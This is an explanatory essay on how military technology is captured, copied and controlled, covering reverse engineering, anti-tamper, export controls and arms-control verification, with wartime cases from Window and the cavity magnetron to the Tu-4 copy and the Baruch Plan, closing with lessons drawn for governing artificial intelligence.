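# How transformative military technology is captured, copied and controlled, from wartime radar to military AI

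## How weapons technology changes hands and how states try to stop it

The diffusion of military technology is the spread of weapons, and of the knowledge to build or defeat them, from the states that first develop them to other states and armed groups. Some of it is voluntary, as when a government sells aircraft to an ally. Much of the rest happens against the owner's wishes, when crews lose equipment in battle or by accident, spies copy documents, or buyers pass on goods they had promised to keep. Governments have responded with secrecy, export licensing rules and treaties.

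Most of the concern is about technology that people describe as transformative, meaning that it changes who can win a war or deter an attack, whereas an ordinary improvement changes only the margin. Officials and commentators often apply the label before anyone has used the weapon against an opponent with time to adapt. Opponents usually do adapt, so a lead that looks decisive in trials may not last beyond their first countermeasures. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), an article on how hard it has become to imitate advanced weapons, describes military innovation as a running exchange in which rivals meet each new weapon with countermeasures and the innovator has to improve it again.

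Suppose a country called Arden has built an aircraft with a large radar on its back. Radar on the ground cannot detect low-flying aircraft beyond the horizon, so pilots from neighbouring Boria could previously approach Arden undetected at low altitude. The new radar, operating from several kilometres up, detects them long before they arrive. The aircraft is transformative if Boria can no longer threaten Arden from the air, but only an expensive improvement if Boria learns to jam the radar within a year. One of the aircraft then comes down in shallow water off Boria's coast.

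### How technology leaves its owner

Salvage is the recovery of lost, sunken, crashed or unexploded equipment by its owner or anyone else. Lifting the wreck would be salvage whether Boria's navy did it or Arden's ships got there first. Capture, a broader term, means getting hold of an opponent's equipment through combat, seizure, defection or accident. It would cover an aircraft whose crew landed at one of Boria's airfields by mistake.

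The condition of the equipment matters a lot. Citizendium's *Technical intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the study of foreign equipment, ranks purchase above a planned raid, and a raid above whatever troops find in an overrun position. Retreating soldiers may have destroyed the critical components or set the controls to misleading values. Defection is also valuable because the equipment usually arrives with someone who can explain it.

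Espionage can deliver drawings, software and test results without the object. After a crash, Arden knows that it has lost an aircraft and can change its codes and radar settings if the design allows it. But Arden may not notice when a spy copies the same information from a contractor's computer, and it may go on trusting settings that Boria already has.

Authorised transfer can also spread technology to a rival indirectly. Arden may sell the aircraft to an ally, which may later resell it, lose it, or let Boria's engineers inspect it. Arden's control then depends on the ally's promises and on how well the ally guards the aircraft. Publishing technical information in scientific papers, patents or sales brochures makes it available to everyone at once, and it cannot then be withdrawn.

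### Countermeasures, parts and copies

Exploitation means studying foreign equipment, usually to find ways to defeat it. *TECHINT Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Technical Intelligence Operations* (2006), a manual shared by the U.S. Army, Navy and Air Force, describes a process that begins when a soldier reports something unfamiliar on the battlefield. Specialists at successively higher levels then study the item until they have a countermeasure. The countermeasure may be technical, such as a new frequency setting in a radar jammer, or it may be a change of plan. For example, if analysts find that an enemy gun fires twice as far as expected, commanders rethink where the enemy will place its forces and what their own should try to do.

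Boria's engineers would therefore start by measuring the radar's frequencies and the pattern in which its beam sweeps, and by working out how its software separates a moving aircraft from the ground behind it. If the set still worked, they could run it on a test range against Boria's own aircraft and note where it lost track of them. A few experienced specialists with good instruments can do all this without knowing how Arden manufactured the transmitter, and a single measurement may be enough to make a jammer more effective.

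Gilli and Gilli point out that a countermeasure cancels an opponent's advantage but does not give the side that uses it the same capability. Boria could blind Arden's radar and still have no way to watch its own approaches.

Harvesting is the simplest use of the wreck. Boria can take out parts that still work and fit them to its own equipment, or read the data in the aircraft's computers, which might include maps, recorded signals or a library for recognising Boria's aircraft. Reusing parts takes little more than a competent workshop. Boria may be able to read the data within hours, or never if Arden encrypted it well. Either way, Boria gets only what was on board, unless the parts are ordinary commercial ones and it can order more.

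To copy the aircraft, Boria has to build new ones that perform as well. The first stage is reverse engineering, which means working out from a finished object how it functions and how to build it. The remaining stages are industrial and can take years, even for a rich state.

### What a copy requires

The first requirement is the design, including the reasons behind it. A copier can measure a panel's thickness from a wreck, but cannot tell which thinner panels cracked in testing, or whether the engineers chose that thickness for strength, for cooling, or because a supplier had it in stock. Copiers will have to change the design because some of the original materials and components will be unobtainable, and they cannot do so safely without knowing the reasons for the original choices.

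Those materials and components are the next obstacle. Gilli and Gilli report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in a 1958 American fighter to 5.6 million in a 2015 one. Each added part can interfere with the others, so the work of making them function together grows much faster than the number of parts.

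A copier also needs precise machine tools. In modern aircraft engines, a variation of a tenth of a millimetre can affect whether the parts work together. Engineers shape and coat stealth aircraft to return little radar energy, but three screw heads protruding slightly from the surface can spoil the effect. Gilli and Gilli say that makers of military aircraft engines use machine tools more precise than any commercial company owns or needs. To find its mistakes, the copier needs test facilities, such as supersonic wind tunnels and radars operating at several frequencies, and people who can interpret the results.

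Economists and management scholars use the term "absorptive capacity" for this base of laboratories, factories, skilled workers and past experience, which allows an organisation to use outside knowledge. Gilli and Gilli argue that imitation is worthwhile only if this capacity is easy to acquire and the innovator's know-how spreads quickly, and that growing complexity has undermined both conditions. Other scholars had expected the reverse, including Michael Horowitz, whom they quote as warning that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Gilli and Gilli's evidence comes from warships, submarines and combat aircraft, where the difficulty lies in integrating the components. Simple weapons made of commercial parts require far less integration.

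The last requirement, and the hardest to see, is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and organisations hold and that drawings and samples do not convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as embodied in people "rather than words, equations, or diagrams". A production engineer with thirty years' experience can often tell which of two designs will be easier to make without being able to say exactly why. According to Gilli and Gilli, shipbuilding workers need six to eight years to reach 90 per cent of their best productivity. Tacit knowledge spreads mainly when people move, so an engineer who changes sides can be more useful to a copier than a complete set of plans.

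MacKenzie and Spinardi treat tacit knowledge as a strong barrier. They argue that if a generation of weapon designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and making them again would be partly reinvention. Dennis (2013) is more guarded in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a study in the CIA's journal. He thinks that a state without tacit knowledge will probably not have to abandon a weapons programme, but will fail more often at the start, spend more and finish later. He adds that the barrier can fall with time. For example, laboratories that once needed a technician with "golden hands" to multiply fragments of DNA now buy a machine and train people to use it. Dennis's view seems safer to apply to other weapons, because it treats tacit knowledge as a source of delay, and evidence can establish how long the delay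 is.

### Denial by owners and suppliers

The owner of a technology can act first, and its oldest method is secrecy. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that a state that hides a capability protects its usefulness in war but gives up the political advantage of letting rivals know about it. For example, a radar cannot deter a rival that doesn't know it exists. Green and Long find that states are more willing to reveal a capability when they might be able to duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

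Holding a weapon back is a stricter form of the same policy. Arden could keep its radar aircraft far from Boria's coast so that Boria could not recover a wreck, but it would lose most of the benefit of owning them. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice mathematically for weapons that may not be usable again after they are used once. In their model, the best time to use such a weapon depends on the current stakes and the weapon's characteristics. They wrote about computer attacks, but the reasoning applies to any device that an opponent can neutralise after examining it once.

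Engineers can build anti-tamper measures into equipment that must be fielded or exported, making it harder or impossible for someone who obtains a weapon to extract its secrets. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the governing US directive, gives their purpose as impeding countermeasures, unintended technology transfer and the alteration of a system. It covers equipment for foreign buyers as well as American forces, because a buyer's aircraft can also crash. The Department's explanatory page, *What Is Anti Tamper*, lists four approaches: deter the attempt, impede it, detect it, and respond. On Arden's aircraft, a sealed housing would impede Boria's engineers. If they opened it, a sensor would detect this and the memory would respond by erasing itself, but they could still measure the antenna.

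States can use export controls, which legally require permission before goods, software or knowledge go abroad, to withhold what a copier lacks. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a commentary on Gilli and Gilli's argument, describes such controls as a barrier to voluntary diffusion by private firms and third countries. They can't affect a wreck that Boria already has, but they can keep Boria from buying the machine tools, special alloys and test equipment it needs to produce copies. They can also attach conditions to Arden's sales so that an ally needs permission before reselling. Export controls work poorly where another supplier will sell the same thing. They are also hard to apply to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, because the machine that cuts a radar housing may also cut parts for washing machines.

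### Negotiated limits and the inspector's problem

States can also agree to limit a weapon, but each then needs some assurance that the others are complying. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether they are. Some of this evidence can come from national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it can use without the others' permission. When these don't provide enough evidence, the parties have to consider letting inspectors in.

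Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see things that the agreement does not cover. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as the main obstacle to arms control. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no prohibited weapons can reveal how best to attack the base. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) finds the same trade-off in every agreement with monitoring provisions, though its severity varies.

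Coe and Vaynman work the problem out as a bargaining model. One state may arm in secret, while another watches and can respond with an arms race or a war. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the joint value of keeping a deal compared with the breakdown that follows a discovered breach, *G* the arming state's gain from success compared with that same breakdown, and *δ* the weight that both sides give to the next period. A deal without inspectors is then possible only if

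*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is the largest reward for compliance that the cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light, either through detection or because the new weapons appear. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. If *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *δ* is close to 1, the expected profit is about 3. If the watching state detects one attempt in ten, the expected loss is 1.9 and the deal fails. If it detects three in ten, the expected loss is 3.7 and the deal can hold.

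Inspections help by raising *τ*, but they can also improve the watching state's prospects in a war at the other state's expense. If the shift is large enough, the watching state does better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. The other state foresees this and refuses access. Even when both states would gain from an agreement, there may be no level of access that is both informative enough and safe enough.

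The model overstates the reliability of inspectors in one respect, because it allows them to miss a violation but never to report one that did not happen. An earlier group of scholars considered domestic politics more important than the trade-off the model emphasizes, pointing to hawks who reject any treaty they consider unsafe. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have this power only because the trade-off is usually severe: if thorough inspection were harmless, governments could allow enough of it to satisfy them. That is plausible for hawks who fear cheating, but less so for those who want the weapons whatever the other side does.

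How severe the trade-off is depends partly on what the parties limit. Suppose Arden and Boria agree on a ceiling of twenty radar aircraft each. The radar on the back is easy to recognise, so satellites can count the aircraft parked in the open, and an inspector at the hangar door can count the rest. The inspector may also notice how many are under repair, which Arden would prefer to keep secret but could probably tolerate. A ceiling on the radar's range would expose more, because Boria's inspectors would have to test the set itself and would obtain the measurements their engineers had hoped to get from the wreck.

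## Wartime capture and the first plan for atomic control, 1939–1949

British and American commanders faced Arden's dilemma repeatedly during the Second World War. Their scientists kept producing devices that would be most useful over enemy territory, where the enemy could also recover them. Before releasing a device, the commanders had to guess how long the enemy would take to understand it, how long it would take to build its own, and which side would gain more once both had it.

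### Foil strips over Hamburg

Radar detects aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. A strip of metal foil about half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects unusually strongly, so a falling cloud of strips can look like a formation of bombers or hide a real one. Researchers in Britain, Germany and the United States had the idea independently, according to Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)*. In 1937 the British researcher Gerald Touch suggested that wires dangling from balloons or parachutes might swamp a radar with false echoes, and in early 1942 Joan Curran investigated the idea at Britain's main radar laboratory. The British called the strips Window.

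Air Marshal Sholto Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, opposed using the strips. According to a 2011 account of the dispute on the history blog The History Man at Large, he expected the Germans to find them, quickly figure out how they worked, and drop their own to blind British radar during raids on British cities. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, wanted to use them to protect his crews. The War Cabinet sided with Douglas. Harris kept asking, and by the spring of 1943 he could point out that most German bombers were in Russia and few were attacking Britain. The government had also used the delay to prepare. A 1950 newspaper article in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past reports that Britain gave the highest priority to building and installing countermeasures against its own device.

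The Royal Air Force first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. Its losses were lower than in any earlier heavy raid on Germany, according to Heinl Radio Business Letter (1945), an American trade newsletter. British listeners overheard German ground controllers and fighter pilots arguing in confusion. The article in Papers Past says bomber losses fell to little more than half their earlier level for some months and claims that they never fully returned to that level. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the following winter, when loss rates rose again and the RAF lost 95 bombers in a single raid on Nuremberg.

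The strips taught the Germans little because they had already considered the same device. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* records that they had held it back for fear that the RAF would copy it, so each air force was protecting a secret that the other already had. German commanders adapted first by changing tactics. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Major Hajo Herrmann had proposed in June that single-engine fighters should hunt over the burning target, where pilots could see the bombers without radar. Controllers also began to broadcast a running commentary on the position of the whole bomber stream, as Harris describes in his memoir, reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*. New equipment took longer. The SN-2 night-fighter radar, whose longer wavelength made the existing strips nearly useless, reached squadrons in quantity that winter. The British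 learned its frequency in July 1944, when a German crew mistakenly landed an aircraft carrying the radar at an English airfield, and they cut new strips to match.

German bombers dropped their own strips over Britain within months of Hamburg, as Douglas had feared, but there were too few bombers to do much damage. The delay in using the strips looks reasonable in 1942, when the Luftwaffe might have returned in force and Britain had no countermeasure. It is much harder to defend by the spring of 1943, because Germany no longer had enough bombers in the west to benefit from copying the strips, and RAF crews were dying for lack of them.

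### The magnetron that fell near Rotterdam

The cavity magnetron is a valve that generates powerful radio waves about ten centimetres long, far shorter than those of earlier radars. Short waves allow a small antenna to produce a narrow beam, so an aircraft can carry a radar that distinguishes a coastline, a river or a city. British engineers used the magnetron in H2S, a downward-pointing radar that let bomber crews find targets through cloud.

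Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted the H2S radar to use a klystron instead of a magnetron. The klystron was a fragile valve that a small explosive charge could destroy. The magnetron's core was a solid copper block, and British tests failed to find a charge that would make it unrecognisable. But the klystron produced too little power, and in the summer of 1942 ministers accepted the risk of losing a magnetron to the enemy because Bomber Command needed a working radar.

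The RAF lost an H2S radar set on the system's second mission, when a Stirling bomber crashed near Rotterdam on the night of 2–3 February 1943. German specialists recovered the set. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, describes the response as unusually fast for wartime Germany. Within two weeks the authorities had set up a committee with far-reaching powers, which first met on 22 February. Germany had been ending its work on centimetre-wave radar, and the find led it to reverse that decision.

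However, Bernard Lovell, who had led the development of H2S, recalled in a filmed interview for Web of Stories that long after the war he had dinner with a man who had collected the wreckage for Telefunken, the German radar manufacturer. The man told him that the find had not particularly surprised them, since they already knew about the magnetron. A remark over dinner is weak evidence against the record of a hurriedly assembled committee, but both can be true, because German engineers could have known that such a valve was possible without knowing that the British had made it powerful enough, and cheap enough, to risk over enemy territory.

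Telefunken copied the valve quickly and had delivered at least four by May 1943. It built only a few complete radars, however, because many parts were scarce, and it probably took the permanent magnets for some of them from other crashed aircraft. German industry also lacked the cobalt that such magnets required, so engineers redesigned the radar around an electromagnet. Night fighters did not receive a radar based on the find until the last months of the war. A receiver that only detected the British transmissions was much simpler, and German forces had one, called Naxos, by the autumn of 1943. A night fighter could use it to home on a bomber that had its H2S switched on.

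Britain gained most from the magnetron at sea. From March 1943 aircraft hunting submarines carried a similar radar, which the warning receivers on German submarines could not detect. The Allies broke the submarine offensive in May, and Naxos, a receiver that could detect the radar, reached the submarines only in the autumn. The release therefore succeeded, but it was a gamble. Germany had the magnetron a month before the anti-submarine radar entered service, and if it had warned its submarine crews sooner, the Allies might have lost much of their advantage.

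### Keeping the proximity fuze at sea

Before the proximity fuze, anti-aircraft gunners had to score a direct hit or set a timer to detonate the shell when they expected it to reach its target. Section T, an American research group under the physicist Merle Tuve, spent the early 1940s putting a tiny radar set into the shell. According to Carnegie Science, where Tuve worked, the set sensed the distance to the target and detonated the shell nearby. The fuze had its first combat success on 5 January 1943, when the cruiser USS *Helena* used it to shoot down a Japanese dive bomber, according to NavWeaps, a naval reference site.

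General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, and some other air generals advised against pursuing the proximity fuze at all, according to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*. They worried that the enemy would copy it or learn to jam it. Arnold had good reason to fear a copy, because his bombers flew in close formation over thousands of German guns. Kevin Allen, a writer on military history, reports that the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British-American command, prohibited the fuze's use anywhere the enemy might recover one. Naval gunners could use it at sea because shells that missed their targets sank. The chiefs did not approve it for land targets on the Continent until October 1944, and American artillery first used it on a large scale that December, in the Battle of the Bulge.

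German troops gathered fragments during the battle but could not piece them together before the war ended. An intelligence estimate of February 1945, cited in the aviation magazine Flight Journal, held that Germany would need at least six months to put a fuze into production after obtaining the technology. Counting from December 1944, the first German fuzes would have appeared in June 1945 at the earliest, after the surrender. If the Allies had released the fuze at the start of 1944, Germany could, by the same estimate, have had it in its guns by that summer, when American bombers were over Germany in large numbers.

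The estimate may have been too cautious. British scientists had built prototypes in the late 1930s but could not make the components small and tough enough or mass-produce the fuze, according to HistoryNet, and they handed their research to the Americans. Japan developed a working version for a bomb and used it once. The principle was therefore no great secret, and the hard part was manufacturing. If Germany would have needed two years to copy the fuze, the ban kept an excellent weapon from Allied artillery in Italy and Normandy without any benefit. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968) credits the fuze with ending the flying-bomb attack on London, which gives too little weight to the armies that overran the launching sites. Still, the delay was easier to justify than the one over Window, because the Allies had far more bombers at risk from a copied fuze than Germany did.

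### Copying the B-29

Germany lost the war before it could finish a copy. The Soviet Union had more time to copy the American bombers that began to arrive in its Far East. It was still neutral in the war between the United States and Japan, and its pact with Japan gave it grounds to intern them. On 29 July 1944 Captain Howard Jarrell made an emergency landing near Vladivostok in a B-29 Superfortress, the most advanced bomber in service. Smithsonian Magazine's *Made in the USSR* identifies it as the first of three that the Soviet Union interned that year, and a fourth crashed. The United States asked for its aircraft back and the Soviet Union refused, according to Pacific Wrecks, a site that catalogues lost wartime aircraft.

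Joseph Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to set aside his own heavy bomber and copy the American B-29 as quickly as possible. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart in Moscow, kept another intact for comparison, and used a third for test flights and crew training, as Warfare History Network describes. Specialists measured each part, identified its material, drew it, and sent the drawing to a factory that would make it. Bayou Renaissance Man's *A compelling story from aviation history* (2014) gives a total of 40,000 detailed drawings by a thousand draftsmen, while other accounts give 105,000 drawings. At critical times the workers had one day off a month. Any deviation from the original was dangerous, because a colleague might report it to the police.

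Exact copying suited a frightened workforce, and it also spared engineers from having to work out why the original designer had chosen each dimension. The first difficulty was the aluminium skin. American sheet was often one-sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, but Soviet mills worked in metric sizes. Rounding up to 2 millimetres would have made the panels 26 per cent heavier, and rounding down to 1.5 would have made them more than 5 per cent thinner, with a loss of strength that might or might not have mattered. Tupolev's engineers had to recalculate the loads, choose a thickness for each part of the structure, and persuade the mills to produce new gauges. Wires, bolts and fittings raised the same problem, and the metallurgists had to identify and reproduce unfamiliar alloys.

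Tupolev used a Soviet engine of similar size and power instead of copying the B-29's, because Soviet engineers had built American Wright engines under licence in the 1930s and had developed larger ones from them. He had the American turbochargers copied, and replaced the machine guns with Soviet cannon. The electronics were more difficult, because the B-29's crew aimed its gun turrets by remote control with the help of mechanical and electrical computers. Soviet industry made little equipment of this kind and had to learn how to make it. The National Interest's *One of America's Most Dangerous Bombers Also Flew for Russia and China* counts sixty design bureaus in the project, and other accounts mention 900 factories and institutes.

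The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than two years after the engineers began work, and weighed only about 1 per cent more than the original. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the first attempts to control atomic energy, say that the US air force dismissed Berlin press reports in November 1946 that a copy was under way. The air force became concerned only when three Tu-4s appeared at an air display near Moscow in 1947.

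The Soviet Union gained a bomber that could carry an atomic bomb, and factories that could now make pressurised cabins, new alloys and complex electrical systems. MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-4*, a page by a company that sells flights in military jets, argues that what the factories learned was as valuable as the aircraft. That is plausible because so many factories took part, though nobody can say how much they would have learned by building Tupolev's own design. The aircraft was soon outdated. It could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight, and by 1950 jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea. The project shows that a state with a strong aircraft industry could copy the best bomber of the 1940s in a few years. It is a poor guide to later decades, however, if Gilli and Gilli are right that complexity has since made copying much harder.

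### What spies and German specialists contributed

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, worked from documents supplied by Soviet intelligence, without an American bomb to dismantle. An agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team who moved to the American laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. He described implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction begins. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians had belatedly identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946.

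Kurchatov wrote many of the questions that Soviet intelligence officers sent abroad. According to an article from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, only he could competently judge the answers during the war, and only he and a few other senior scientists could do so after August 1945. They could learn from a spy's report which method to try, but their colleagues still had to build reactors, extract plutonium and machine it.

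The United States also published some of what the Soviet project needed. In August 1945 it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic project. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, supported publication because he wanted to justify the cost and mark out what scientists could discuss in public. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The first American edition mentioned an unforeseen "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford, in which by-products of the reaction absorbed neutrons and stopped it. Groves had the passage removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions, and the deletion drew their attention to the problem he wanted to hide.

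The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy in history. Later estimates are more modest. The Nuclear Museum, an American museum and online archive, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union six months to two years, and an essay published by the Federation of American Scientists mentions about two years. On these figures, the test would have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951 without espionage.

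The estimates vary widely partly because historians disagree about what was delaying the project. Design information saves little time if the plutonium is not ready. Herbert York, an American weapons physicist, became less sure of the spies' importance after seeing Soviet progress in other fields. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, also quotes him as saying that repeating an achievement is always easier, even for someone who knows only that the first attempt succeeded. Even by the largest estimate, most of the achievement was due to Soviet science and industry. In 1945 the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected a Soviet bomb within three or four years, while Groves said it would take twenty.

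After Germany's defeat, the victors took people as well as equipment. The United States shipped home parts for about a hundred V-2 rockets and tons of documents, and recruited Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues. Soviet teams reached the rocket works after the Americans had removed many of the best specimens and specialists. They restarted some production in Germany with the engineers who remained, and in October 1946 moved more than 2,000 German specialists from various fields to the Soviet Union. A Soviet-built copy of the V-2 flew in October 1948. Once Soviet engineers had learned the work, the Soviet government sent the Germans home.

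German know-how also helped the Soviet atomic project where it was weakest. The chemist Nikolaus Riehl, who had directed uranium production for a German company, led the team that produced pure uranium metal at a plant near Moscow. Soviet searchers had found more than a hundred tons of uranium compounds in Germany, which Kurchatov reportedly thought had saved him a year. These cases support MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that tacit knowledge travels with people, and Dennis's view that it is a source of delay, because a state that lacked the right people could recruit or seize them and have its own engineers learn from them.

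### An international owner for atomic energy

Some of the scientists who built the bomb had expected it to spread and wanted an agreement before it did. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union, but neither did. After Hiroshima the idea gained official support, and in January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out controls. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member.

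The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, but concluded that the facts "preclude any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" if nations kept their own atomic industries. Wu sets out their reasons. A country that wants electricity and a country that wants bombs both mine uranium, refine it and run reactors, so an inspector who finds a reactor learns almost nothing unless he knows what its owner intends. To be sure that nobody diverted any material, inspectors would have to follow it through every stage. That would take a great many inspectors who knew as much as the engineers under inspection, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would want the job. They also predicted that large numbers of foreign inspectors would cause resentment, being "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others",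 and that a country expecting its rivals to cheat would be tempted to cheat first.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the refineries, the uranium separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Any national mine or plutonium reactor would then be a violation whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only have to establish that it existed. Because mining comes years before a finished bomb, other countries would have time to react. The Authority would research weapons as well as peaceful uses, which would keep its staff ahead of anyone trying to cheat and help attract good scientists. It would distribute its plants among several countries so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

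Nations could keep activities that the consultants considered safe, such as small research reactors and power stations, under licence from the Authority. This part of the plan depended on "denaturing", adding another isotope of the same element to reactor fuel so that it could still produce power but not explode. Groves and several scientists objected at once that denaturing was unreliable, and nobody has made it work as the consultants hoped. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process with enough effort. They also acknowledged that sharing knowledge and plants with the Authority would end the American monopoly sooner, though they thought it would end anyway.

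### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's ban

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present a proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and made substantive changes to it. The plan he presented on 14 June 1946 gave the Authority "dominion" over raw materials but left room for private companies to mine them, as mining executives had lobbied for. He wanted to begin with a survey of uranium resources, including those in the Soviet Union, while the United States would still be giving up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, protested that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

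Baruch also added penalties. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement open, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes. Baruch listed specific offences, such as possessing a bomb, and demanded swift and certain punishment. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect itself.

The veto dominated the public debate, although several Americans considered it irrelevant. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that only war would be a strong enough sanction against a great power that broke the treaty, and the other powers could go to war without a vote. Baruch may have opposed the veto with the Senate in mind. He had promised its foreign relations committee that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards, and a treaty that let the offender block its own punishment would have been hard to defend there. But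 he had told the public that everything depended on the veto, which left him little room to compromise.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. The parties would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators, while a United Nations committee studied how to ensure compliance. Gromyko defended the veto and rejected the proposed inspections as incompatible with sovereignty. Because only the United States had atomic weapons, it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

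In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet agreement, and by early 1947 the plan had no real chance of adoption, according to the US Energy Department's history. Delegates kept talking until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

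### Competing explanations of the failure

One explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any plan. He had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Documents from Stalin's files, collected in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. There is still some doubt that he would have rejected any plan, since he may have found an agreement undesirable because of the terms on offer.

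Other explanations emphasize the American role. Many US officials expected the monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to trade it away. With American troops going home, they also relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. Wu faults American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union would require. Zaidi and Dafoe add that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. This is strong evidence that Washington did not try very hard, but it does not show that a better offer would have succeeded.

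The account based on access is the most persuasive because it explains why both governments were reluctant. The Soviet Union had just lost much of its industry in the war, and it hid its weaknesses as carefully as its strengths. Inspectors looking for hidden mines and reactors would have needed to travel freely, and they would have shown American planners what to bomb and how little the Soviet Union could do in return. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts a refusal in this situation. International ownership would have made a reactor easier to judge once inspectors had found it, but they would still have had to search the country for undeclared reactors.

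The order of the steps was also a problem, because whichever side went first, the United States in disarming or the Soviet Union in opening its territory, would have to trust the other. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that removing any single cause would not have prevented it. They doubt that better-informed policymaking would have helped much, and think success would have required a far more drastic change, such as equal military power on both sides or Stalin's death in 1945.

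### Lessons for later technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with artificial intelligence in mind and draw nine lessons for controlling powerful technologies. The most encouraging is that a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy after a shock. The United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, formally offered to hand them to an international body. But such support can be shallow. Baruch and his colleagues backed international control only as long as it required no serious American concession, and abandoned it when the Soviet Union refused their terms.

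Secrecy also distorted the debate. Much of the American public believed that a single "atomic secret" kept the Soviet Union from building the bomb. Scientists explained repeatedly, with little effect, that the basic physics was already public and that the real obstacles were industrial. According to Wu, polls found less support for international control when the question mentioned bomb secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe consider technical experts influential in such debates but open to the charge of political naivety. The consultants' faith in denaturing shows that experts can also be wrong about the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe also observe that control is much easier when people can cleanly and verifiably separate a technology's dangerous uses from its productive ones. The consultants needed that separation so badly that they relied on denaturing, which nobody had demonstrated.

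Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about artificial intelligence, draws the narrower conclusion that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, which inspects nuclear industries that nations still own. This fairly reflects what governments proved willing to accept, though the consultants had rejected such an arrangement because they thought it would not be safe enough.

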